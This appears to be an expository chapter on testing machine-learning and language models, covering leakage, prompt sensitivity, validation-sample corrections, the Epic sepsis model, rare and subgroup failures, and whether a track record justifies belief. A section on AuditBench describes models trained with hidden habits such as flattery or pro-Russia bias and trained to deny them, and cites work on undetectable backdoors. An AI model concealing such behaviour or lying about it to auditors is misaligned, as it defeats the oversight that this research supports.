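Even when every condition holds, the result describes average performance, which can hide rare but serious failures. Within that limit the argument is hard to fault, and none of the conditions requires the tester to know the training data. But because fresh cases take time and money to collect, people often test a model on existing records, which it may have trained on.

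### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage is overlap between the training data and the cases used to test the model. Suppose a language model's corpus contained half the documents in an archive, and the model makes errors on 10% of those and 30% of the rest. A random sample from the archive will show an error rate of about 20%. If a researcher collects mostly well-known documents, 80% of them from the corpus, the rate will be about 14%. On documents written next year, it will be about 30%. Each figure is right for some population, but a researcher who doesn't know what the corpus contained cannot tell how far the first two are from the third.

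Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give a general formula for this error. They treat the model as a black box and ask what a researcher must know to use it properly. In a prediction problem, the researcher uses texts to forecast an outcome and reports the average loss. This average is off by

measured loss − true loss = average of (r − 1) × loss

where the average runs over the population of texts. For each text, r compares the chance that texts with the same training history enter the researcher's sample with the chance for texts in general. In the archive, documents from the corpus make up 50% of the population but 80% of the well-known ones, so r is 1.6 for them and 0.4 for the rest. The formula gives ½ × 0.6 × 10% − ½ × 0.6 × 30%, or −6 points, which is the gap between 14% and 20%.

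To test for leakage, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and asked for the rest. The model completed 344 of them word for word. Some descriptions end in stock phrases that a model could guess, but one of the halves it reproduced was almost 20 words long. A model can also benefit from a text without memorising it, so failure to complete a text is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

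GPT-4o also predicted from the description alone whether each bill would pass. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate, which the researchers attribute to leakage. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6% and 94.0%. The model correctly predicted passage for only about a fifth of the bills that passed the House. These scores are therefore weak evidence of leakage. The completions are stronger evidence, but they show only that the model had trained on the descriptions, not that it had trained on the votes.

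Sarkar and Vafa found a more direct sign of leaked outcomes in an experiment that Ludwig and colleagues cite. When they asked the language model Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019, it mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

Telling a model to ignore later information does not solve the problem. With that instruction, GPT-4o still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly, and its exact completions on 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 rose from 60 to 73.

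### Tests that rule leakage out

Testers can avoid leakage without a full list of the training data. If a developer publishes a model's parameters on a certain date, documents written after that date cannot have been in its training data. Some researchers train models only on text from before a known date, so that others can test them on later events. Testers can also use confidential records if they are confident that the records never left the institution.

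Random sampling from a complete archive also removes the error in the formula, because r is then 1 for every document. This holds even if the model has memorised part of the archive, since the sample contains memorised documents in the right proportion. The result still applies only to the archive, as with the 20% above.

Ludwig and colleagues advise against using closed models such as GPT and Claude for prediction research, since outsiders do not know their training data and the companies may keep updating them. Test questions that researchers send to a company may also end up in later training. These are good reasons not to test a closed model on old records. A tester could still have the model predict events that have not happened yet, such as next year's votes in Congress, and check the saved answers afterward, because the outcomes cannot be in the training data. The tester has to wait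 for the results, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

### When the choice of model or prompt changes the finding

Researchers also use language models to measure things, for example by labeling thousands of headlines as good or bad news for a company. They then study how the labels relate to another variable. Ludwig and colleagues call this an estimation problem. A careful reader could have produced the labels, but not at that scale.

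The researchers had five OpenAI models label headlines from 2019, using nine prompts for each model. The prompts asked for the same judgment but varied in format, the role assigned to the model, or whether they included an instruction to think step by step. For each of the 45 combinations, the researchers estimated how a "good news" label related to the company's later stock return. The table gives these estimates in percentage points.

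| Days after the headline | 5th percentile of estimates | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.48 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −1.79 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 10 | −1.58 | 0.64 | 1.19 |

With the same headlines and stock prices, one researcher could thus report a positive relation and another a negative one. (The calculation also included the model's rating of how big the news was, so the figures are not simply average returns after good news.)

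The results for Congress were less dramatic. Four models labelled 10,000 bills by policy topic, and the researchers related the topics to each sponsor's party and ideology and to the chamber where the bill began. The estimates varied a good deal in size. For health bills, the estimated effect of a Democratic sponsor ran from 0.3 to 1.6 points between the 5th and 95th percentiles. But only one of the 15 reported relations had a range that clearly crossed zero. A bill's topic is probably easier to label consistently than a headline's tone.

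Even a highly accurate model can still distort a finding, because the effect depends on which bills it mislabels. Suppose 15% of each party's bills concern health, and a model labels every bill correctly except that it misses a tenth of the Democrats' health bills. The model labels more than 98% of bills correctly, but its labels make health bills appear 1.5 percentage points less common among Democrats, when the true rates are equal. That false gap is about as large as the typical estimate for health bills in the experiment.

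Agreement between several models doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Their training data overlap, so they may well make the same mistakes.

### Correcting a model with a validation sample

Someone who can label a few hundred cases by hand can correct the average of the model's outputs without knowing why the model makes mistakes. These cases are a validation sample, a small set from the target population with trusted labels.

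Suppose a model marks 52% of 10,000 product reviews as positive. People then label another 500 reviews, drawn at random from the same source. The model marks 50% of these as positive, but the people mark only 44%. The model's rate is 6 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 reviews is 52 − 6 = 46%.

The people's own figure of 44% is also a fair estimate, but it leaves out useful information. The model labeled a smaller share of the 500 reviews positive than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 500 happened to be slightly less positive than the 10,000 overall. The correction adjusts for this.

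*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of such an estimate for yes-or-no labels:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the share that the model marks as positive among n cases, m is the number of cases that people check, d is the share of those on which the model and people disagree, and b is the model's average error. Suppose they disagree on 14% of the 500 reviews, with the model alone marking 10% as positive and the people alone marking 4%. Then

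0.52 × 0.48/10,000 + (0.14 − 0.06²)/500 ≈ 0.000298

The square root of the variance is about 0.0173. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives a margin of 3.4 points. With the hand labels alone, the variance is 0.44 × 0.56/500 and the margin is 4.4 points. Without the model, people would have to read about 830 reviews to get a margin of 3.4 points.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions. This is perhaps the best argument that users don't need to know how a model was trained, because here even a badly biased model gives a usable result.

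A bad model may still waste effort. In the example, if the model and the people disagreed on more than about 24% of the reviews, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with an adjustable weight λ, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies to reducing the number of hand labels needed. For the reviews, the weighted estimate is

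44% + λ × (52% − 50%)

A weight of 0 leaves out the model's predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier 46%. The variance is lowest at a weight of about 0.69, which gives 45.4% with a margin of about 3.1 points. A worse model would get a smaller weight. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that a model is often more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others, so using its predictions for every kind can make the estimate worse than using only the more accurate predictions.

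The number of hand labels still limits precision. With the same disagreement rate and full weight on the model, narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 hand-labelled reviews, compared with about 2,400 without the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predictions as trusted labels will plan studies that are too small.

How much a model helps depends on how closely its predictions follow the truth. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health correlated at about .44 with their answers, close to the result for a statistical model trained on 1,000 survey responses. With unlimited predictions, weighted optimally, a correlation of .44 reduces the variance of the survey estimate by about 20%, so 1,000 interviews would give roughly the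 precision of 1,240. That is a useful gain, but nowhere near enough for the predictions to replace the interviews.

### How well the correction works in practice

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on the congressional bills, since trained annotators had already labelled them all by topic. They drew 5,000 bills, revealed the annotators' labels for 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of model, prompt and relation. They estimated each relation from the model's labels, estimated separately how the model's errors varied with the sponsor or chamber, and subtracted. (The main text of the paper prints a plus sign in this formula, but the appendix has the correct minus.)

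A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Without the correction, the typical rate was 92% for GPT-4o but only 78% for GPT-5-nano, and in the worst cases it fell below 40%. With the correction, the typical rate was about 93% for every model. The corrected estimates were also more precise on average than estimates from the 250 hand labels alone. The researchers report similar results with only 125 hand labels, although the intervals for GPT-3.5-Turbo then contained the true value about 90% of the time.

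Leakage can also spoil a validation sample. If a model had memorised people's labels for the 500 reviews, its outputs would match all 500, and the correction would be zero however wrong the model was about the other 10,000. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the confidence intervals become too narrow if the same cases are used to train the model and to correct it. Choosing new reviews at random and labelling them only after the developer has finished the model avoids this.

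### A sepsis score that hospitals could not inspect

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although little about it was public. Epic had reported that the model scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

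In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. When comparing a stay with sepsis to one without, the model gave the sepsis stay the higher score 63% of the time. At the threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

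There were 2,552 stays with sepsis, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2.7 points on the share of missed cases. The true margin is somewhat larger because some patients stayed more than once. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but the 63% doesn't depend on the threshold.

The Michigan result may not hold at other hospitals. A 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network found that the model's performance varied considerably between them. A buyer would therefore need to test the model on its own patients.

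The test also did not identify the cause. Reporters at STAT, a medical news site, found that the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. In 2024, another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test when they suspect a serious infection, and found that the model did little better than chance. Testing alone could have revealed this, but knowing the inputs made it much easier to choose the right test.

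Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Tests of the old version provide little evidence of how well the new one works, and each hospital that follows the advice has a different model to test.

### Checking a seller's claim with few examples

Testing a model on fresh data can measure its error rate but can't show whether a better model was possible. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who wants a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80% with a few hundred cases. To judge whether 80% is good, the buyer would also need to know how accurate the best available rule is, and finding that rule might take as much data as training a model from scratch.

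Goldwasser and colleagues consider a buyer who has little data and does not trust the seller. They ask whether the seller can prove to this buyer that the model is nearly the best of its kind. They require that an honest seller can almost always convince the buyer and that a dishonest seller almost never can, even with unlimited computing power.

Their simplest example uses rules with a single cut-off. Suppose a seller offers a rule that approves loans above a certain income, and the rule is wrong for 15% of applicants. The seller claims that every other income cut-off is wrong for at least 14%. To prove it, the seller points out that 14% of applicants had incomes below $30,000 and repaid their loans, while another 14% had incomes above $40,000 and defaulted.

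A cut-off of $30,000 or more rejects everyone in the low-income group, who all repaid, while a lower one approves everyone in the high-income group, who all defaulted. Any cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 14% of applicants. The buyer only has to check the sizes of the two groups and the error rate of the seller's rule, and doesn't need to find the best cut-off or learn how the seller found its own. A random sample of 958 applicants is enough to measure all three quantities to within five percentage points, by Hoeffding's inequality with three comparisons.

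For richer families of rules, the seller can send a description of the whole population. The buyer uses a random sample to check whether any rule in the family would have a noticeably different error rate in the real population than in the description. If none would, the buyer can use the description to compare the seller's rule with the best one in the family. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) uses this method for rules that consist of k separate intervals. The number of examples the buyer needs grows with the square root of k, whereas the number needed to learn such a rule grows with k.

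In other protocols, the seller looks up answers for the buyer. The buyer mixes in cases whose answers it already knows, and a seller who often lies will get some of those wrong. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) applies such methods to rules that depend on only a few of the recorded facts about each case. If every combination of facts is equally likely, the number of random examples the buyer needs depends on how many facts matter, not on how many are recorded.

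The savings have limits. According to Shafer, the number of examples needed to check any family of rules grows at least as fast as the square root of the family's richness, and Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a family for which checking takes about as many examples as learning. The results also cover rules much simpler than a large language model, so for now they show what is possible in principle and are of little use to someone buying such a model.

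Competition between sellers can reduce the buyer's work further. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a buyer who must choose between two models with the help of two competing sellers, at least one of whom is honest. The buyer draws random cases and asks both sellers for the correct answers and for each model's outputs. The buyer can accept whatever they agree on. If they disagree, the buyer checks one disputed item and then relies on the seller who got it right. A single check is enough, but the buyer must be able to find the true answer for whichever case is in dispute. A hospital might be able to do that for an old X-ray by ordering another scan, but it can't find out now how healthy a patient will be next year.

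## Failures that average accuracy does not reveal

A few hundred random cases are enough to measure a model's average error rate, but the average does not show which cases the model gets wrong. One X-ray program might miss 2% of fractures in every kind of patient, while another with the same average misses almost none in adults and most of them in infants.

### What a test without failures rules out

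Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test at all. Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently and at random. The chance that the test contains no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

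p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. (Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 cases. It is much looser because it has to hold whatever the error rate is.)

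The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. Experience with similar models may be a good reason to think so, but the clean test alone doesn't establish it.

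### Rare failures in heavy use

Whether one failure in 1,000 matters depends partly on how often people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. The table shows this estimate for a service that receives a million queries a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
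|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A test of ordinary size usually cannot distinguish between models whose failure rates are both low but differ a hundredfold. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test queries without a failure, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.9% chance. At a million queries a day, the first model would fail about 100 times a day and the second about once.

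A language model that chooses its words partly at random can also fail on rare occasions when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For OLMo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

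An automatic judge decided which of the 10,000 answers to each request were harmful. If it wrongly flagged an average of one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The judge's false alarm rate is presumably lower than that, since it flagged no answers for about four-fifths of the requests to OLMo.

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure such low rates. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 500 answers will usually contain none. Angell and colleagues got usable estimates from 500 answers by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered copy. The method needs the model's parameters, so customers of a closed model cannot use it. Angell and colleagues also found that a harmless rewording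 of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model fails severely, using only its outputs. It applies to failures that vary in degree, such as answers that use far too much computing time. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of over 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces over 5,000, and one in ten of those produces over 20,000. A tester can measure each fraction separately, starting from prompts that reached the previous length, and multiply them to estimate that one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer of over 20,000 words. This works only if milder versions of the failure lead up to the severe one, which rules out models that behave perfectly until they fail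 completely.

Some methods use the riskiest answers in a test to predict the worst failures in later use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that these predictions tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

### Small groups inside a good average

If a group makes up a share s of the population, then

overall error = s × (error in the group) + (1 − s) × (error in everyone else)

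If a group makes up a fraction s of the population, the model's error rate within that group can be as high as its overall error rate divided by s, up to 100%. For example, a model that is wrong about 4% of people could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 4% of the population.

British police use face-recognition software for about 25,000 searches a month, comparing pictures from sources such as security cameras with photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the software wrongly returned someone as a match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. These figures come from a lower accuracy setting, and the laboratory found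 the bias only in limited circumstances.

Suppose that 85% of searches concerned white people, 10% Asian people and 5% Black people. The overall rate would be about 0.7%, which might satisfy a buyer who didn't know that the rate for Black women was nearly 250 times the rate for white people. The 5.5% rate for Black people is also an average, and it depends on who was in the test. It fits a sample with slightly more Black women than Black men. If nine in ten searches for Black people concerned men, the same rates for Black women and Black men would average about 1.4%.

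The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing to have learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A small test can easily miss a large difference, so how reassuring this is depends on the number of test searches in each group.

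Hoeffding's inequality gives the numbers a tester needs for each group, at 95% confidence.

| What the tester wants to know | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| One group's error rate, to within 5 points | 738 |
| Five groups' error rates, all to within 5 points | 1,060 |
| The difference between two groups' error rates, to within 5 points | 1,476 |

A random sample of 738 people would include only about 30 from a group that makes up 4% of the population, and the margin of error for that group would be 25 points. To include 738 people from the group, a random sample of the whole population would need about 18,450 people. Sampling each group separately usually requires fewer people, and weighting the results by the groups' true shares gives the overall average.

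*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, points out that the rule of three also applies to each group separately. If 150 of the 3,000 people in a test with no failures were over 80, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 2%, compared with 0.1% for everyone tested.

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on one kind of task. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests how well models perceive images. Overall accuracy ranges from 24.0% to 65.6% across models, but no model answers more than 27.5% of the counting questions correctly. Even the model with the best average would probably be unreliable for counting stock on warehouse shelves.

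To run any of these tests, the tester has to think of the group and be able to tell who belongs to it. A record of how many training examples came from each group would at least suggest which groups to test.

### Equal test scores under changed conditions

A test may also miss a group that doesn't exist yet, such as images from a new kind of camera that a hospital buys later. Shortcuts are one reason models fail on such cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Some of these models may handle new conditions well and others badly, but their held-out scores give the developer no reason to pick one over another.

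The researchers showed this by training the same kind of model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. They compared the models on stress tests, which cover behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not. A stress test can involve comparing results across groups within the test data, using data collected under different conditions, or changing one detail of an input and checking whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

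They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet in this way. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

Even on ordinary photographs, two of these classifiers gave different answers 16% of the time. A company could therefore retrain its model with a new seed and report the same accuracy, even though about one output in six had changed.

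In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test, but they differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and women's actual share of each occupation ranged from .26 to .51. Because the versions had the same training data and objective, a user could not have learned how much a particular version relied on stereotypes from even a complete account of both, but could have found out by testing it.

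Differences in accuracy between versions of a model are hard to measure within small groups. Ten versions of a program for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy within several skin types. Chance could easily explain the variation for one type, which had only 109 test images, but was a less likely explanation for another, which had 798, though the researchers called that analysis exploratory.

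Newer systems have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of recorded English to adapt a speech-recognition model built on a language model, producing six versions with different random seeds. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words. On held-out recordings from the original collection, the six versions' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, another collection, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the version that did best on the original collection did worst.

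On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between the six versions. The usual 95% confidence interval for one version, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. The narrower interval is the right one for a buyer who tests the exact model they will use, but the wider spread matters to a buyer relying on a published result for a model the developer has since retrained.

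When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, including harder recordings, the random seed had much less effect on most comparisons between groups, though some differences remained. All their versions started from the same trained model, so training from scratch might produce larger differences.

Larger models may also vary less with the random seed used in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models with different seeds drift apart early in training and later become more alike again, while smaller ones never reconverge. But the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, and an average over ordinary text reveals little about rare words. The study compared next-word predictions, so it doesn't show that larger models behave alike in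 unfamiliar situations.

### Right once but not every time

Average accuracy over single attempts also doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer again. Two models can each be right 97% of the time, one because it is always wrong on the same 3% of questions, and the other because it has an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt. If each question is asked four times, the first model gets all four answers right on 97% of questions, and the second on about 89% (0.97⁴).

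The model with random errors looks worse on this measure, but its errors are easier to fix. Taking the majority of three answers would cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. This wouldn't help with the other model, which returns the same wrong answers every time. A user who knows only that both models are 97% accurate can't tell whether asking again would improve the answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and related variants, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

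Some of that drop follows from arithmetic, since requiring several correct answers in a row lowers any score that starts below 100%. The drop still matters to a business that wants to automate a task without checking each result. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is full of questions that are unusually hard for models. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how reliably these models handle easy tasks in general. The five models were available in the spring of 2026, and later models may not share all their weaknesses, but the exam still does not measure how common such questions are in everyday use.

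### Behaviours that nobody thought to test for

A tester can measure consistency, accuracy within groups and performance under changed conditions after deciding to look for them. A model may also have a habit that no one has thought of. To test how well an investigator can find such habits, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted them in models.

Researchers trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some copies flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The researchers used four versions of the training for each behaviour, which produced 56 models, and also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

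The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it questioned a model at length and then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. Over 16 attempts per model, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time using the best of the extra tools. That tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format.

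Success in finding the behaviour depended heavily on how the model had learned it. Half the models had learned it from documents describing it, and half from example conversations in which an assistant displayed it. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four kinds of training and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. So an auditor who does not know how a model was trained cannot tell how strongly a failed search suggests that the behaviour is absent. The failure is decent evidence of absence if the search would have found the behaviour nine times in ten, but weak evidence if it would have found it only twice in ten.

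These percentages do not apply directly to commercial models. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, because a real auditor would have to follow up all ten. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report a behaviour in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually from a large corpus. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might find more.

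Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that used only its outputs. The training material would have been far more useful, because anyone who could read the documents or conversations used to plant a behaviour would have had little trouble identifying it.

Better tools may not be enough against a dishonest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that for certain kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can leave flaws that no feasible inspection of the finished model will find.

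## Whether a good track record justifies belief

A buyer who cannot inspect a model or rule out hidden flaws may still have a long record of its correct outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record justifies believing the next output. They disagree about both what justification requires and what one can infer from a success rate about a single new case.

### Reliability without a view inside

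The philosopher Juan Durán defends the more permissive answer in *Beyond Transparency* (2026), arguing from three premises. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases. People can establish this tendency from outside indicators, without following the computation from input to output.

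Durán calls this view computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Eyesight is the standard example. Someone who sees that a door is closed is justified in believing it, even if they don't know how vision works.

Durán sorts the indicators into three groups. The last column of the table adds what an outsider would need in order to check them.

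| Indicators | Examples | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, handling of errors, how developers collected and curated the data | Fresh test cases for accuracy, the developer's records for most of the rest |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge among the developers, established theories built into the model | The developer's records |
| Acceptance by a research community | Repeated results, open debate, agreement with accepted findings | The outputs and published research |

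Many of these indicators concern how people specified and built the system. Durán's view therefore still requires some knowledge of a model's origins, though not of its inner workings, and users of an undocumented model can check only some of the indicators. Durán doesn't say how much weight each indicator deserves and accepts that they can conflict, so it is hard to tell how much the ones they can't check matter.

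Durán's main example of an accurate model that does not justify belief in its outputs is Wu and Zhang's classifier of criminal faces. The accuracy of about 95% that he cites is a ranking score, not the share of faces that the classifier labelled correctly. He objects that the classifier had no connection to research on crime, but the sources of the photographs seem a better reason for disbelief. If the classifier had identified offenders just as well in a random sample of the public, criminologists would have had to explain why it worked, but the lack of a theory would not have been a reason to reject its outputs.

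A good track record is evidence that a model tends to be right, but a model can have a good record without that tendency. For example, a model that returned "no sepsis" for every patient during a month without sepsis would have a perfect record even though it could not detect the disease.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone cannot justify belief in the reliability of deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). The record of deep learning in general is little help, because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have discarded. One model's score on held-out data is not enough either, since models with equal scores can behave differently in use, and the test may omit rare kinds of cases.

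This objection is strong when a model's scores come from the developer's own collection of cases. It is weaker when the model is tested on random cases from the target population, because such a test supports a statistical guarantee about the average error, however the model works internally. But a doctor can't decide what to believe about one patient from the average error alone.

### Being in a position to know

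Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, sets a higher standard, under which an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Vandenburgh argues that trusting an output means believing it and acting on it without further inquiry, and that people should do this only with what they know. This standard is higher because a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge.

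Suppose a stopped clock shows 8:14, and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. Their belief is true, and clocks are usually reliable, but they do not know the time. If they had looked a minute later, they would have formed the same belief, and it would have been false. Vandenburgh uses this kind of case to explain a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all the similar situations in which the person would still hold it.

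A belief can be unsafe even when it is probably true. If the Blue Bus company runs 80% of a city's buses, blaming it for a bus crash that nobody saw will usually be right, but most people think a court needs better evidence. A model that returns "healthy" for everyone because a disease is rare provides only the same kind of statistical support.

A model can meet the safety condition even if it uses irrelevant information. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report the value of x from two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. It calculates

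z = x + 0.3xy

and returns 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant y changes the calculation but never the answer. Finding an irrelevant feature in a model's workings is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that its users lack knowledge.

The easiest premise to reject is that people should act only on what they know. Doctors often treat a likely infection before a laboratory confirms it, and in an emergency they would be wrong to wait. A defender of the premise can reply that the doctor knows how likely the infection is and acts on that. This narrows the dispute, since a good record can justify the belief that outputs of a certain kind are right nine times in ten, but the belief that this patient is infected needs evidence that depends on the patient.

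### Decisions that people can contest

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) largely accepts reliabilism as an account of when people may believe a model, but argues that decisions about someone's liberty or livelihood also need moral justification. The person affected must be able to contest the decision, and someone must be answerable for it. A defendant can explain extenuating circumstances to a judge, but the explanation will not change a risk score. The paper therefore recommends using the model within human procedures that allow challenges and assign responsibility.

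Accuracy cannot meet these requirements, because even if a model were wrong about only one defendant in a hundred, that defendant would need a way to object.

A court or hospital could offer appeals without disclosing anything about a model's training, but people appealing would then be unable to raise some of the best objections. A patient passed over by the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have asked a doctor for a second opinion. But without knowing what the algorithm was trained to predict, the patient could not have objected that the score predicted costs instead of need.

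### Which class of cases a success rate describes

The reference-class problem is that a success rate describes a class of cases, but every new case belongs to many classes. In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a version of it against reliabilism. The same belief may come from eyesight, eyesight at dusk, and eyesight at dusk without glasses, each with a different success rate.

Suppose a hospital has tested a pneumonia model on 2,000 of its patients. A doctor now has the model's result for a 74-year-old woman who once had part of a lung removed and whose X-ray came from a portable machine. She belongs to every class in this invented table.

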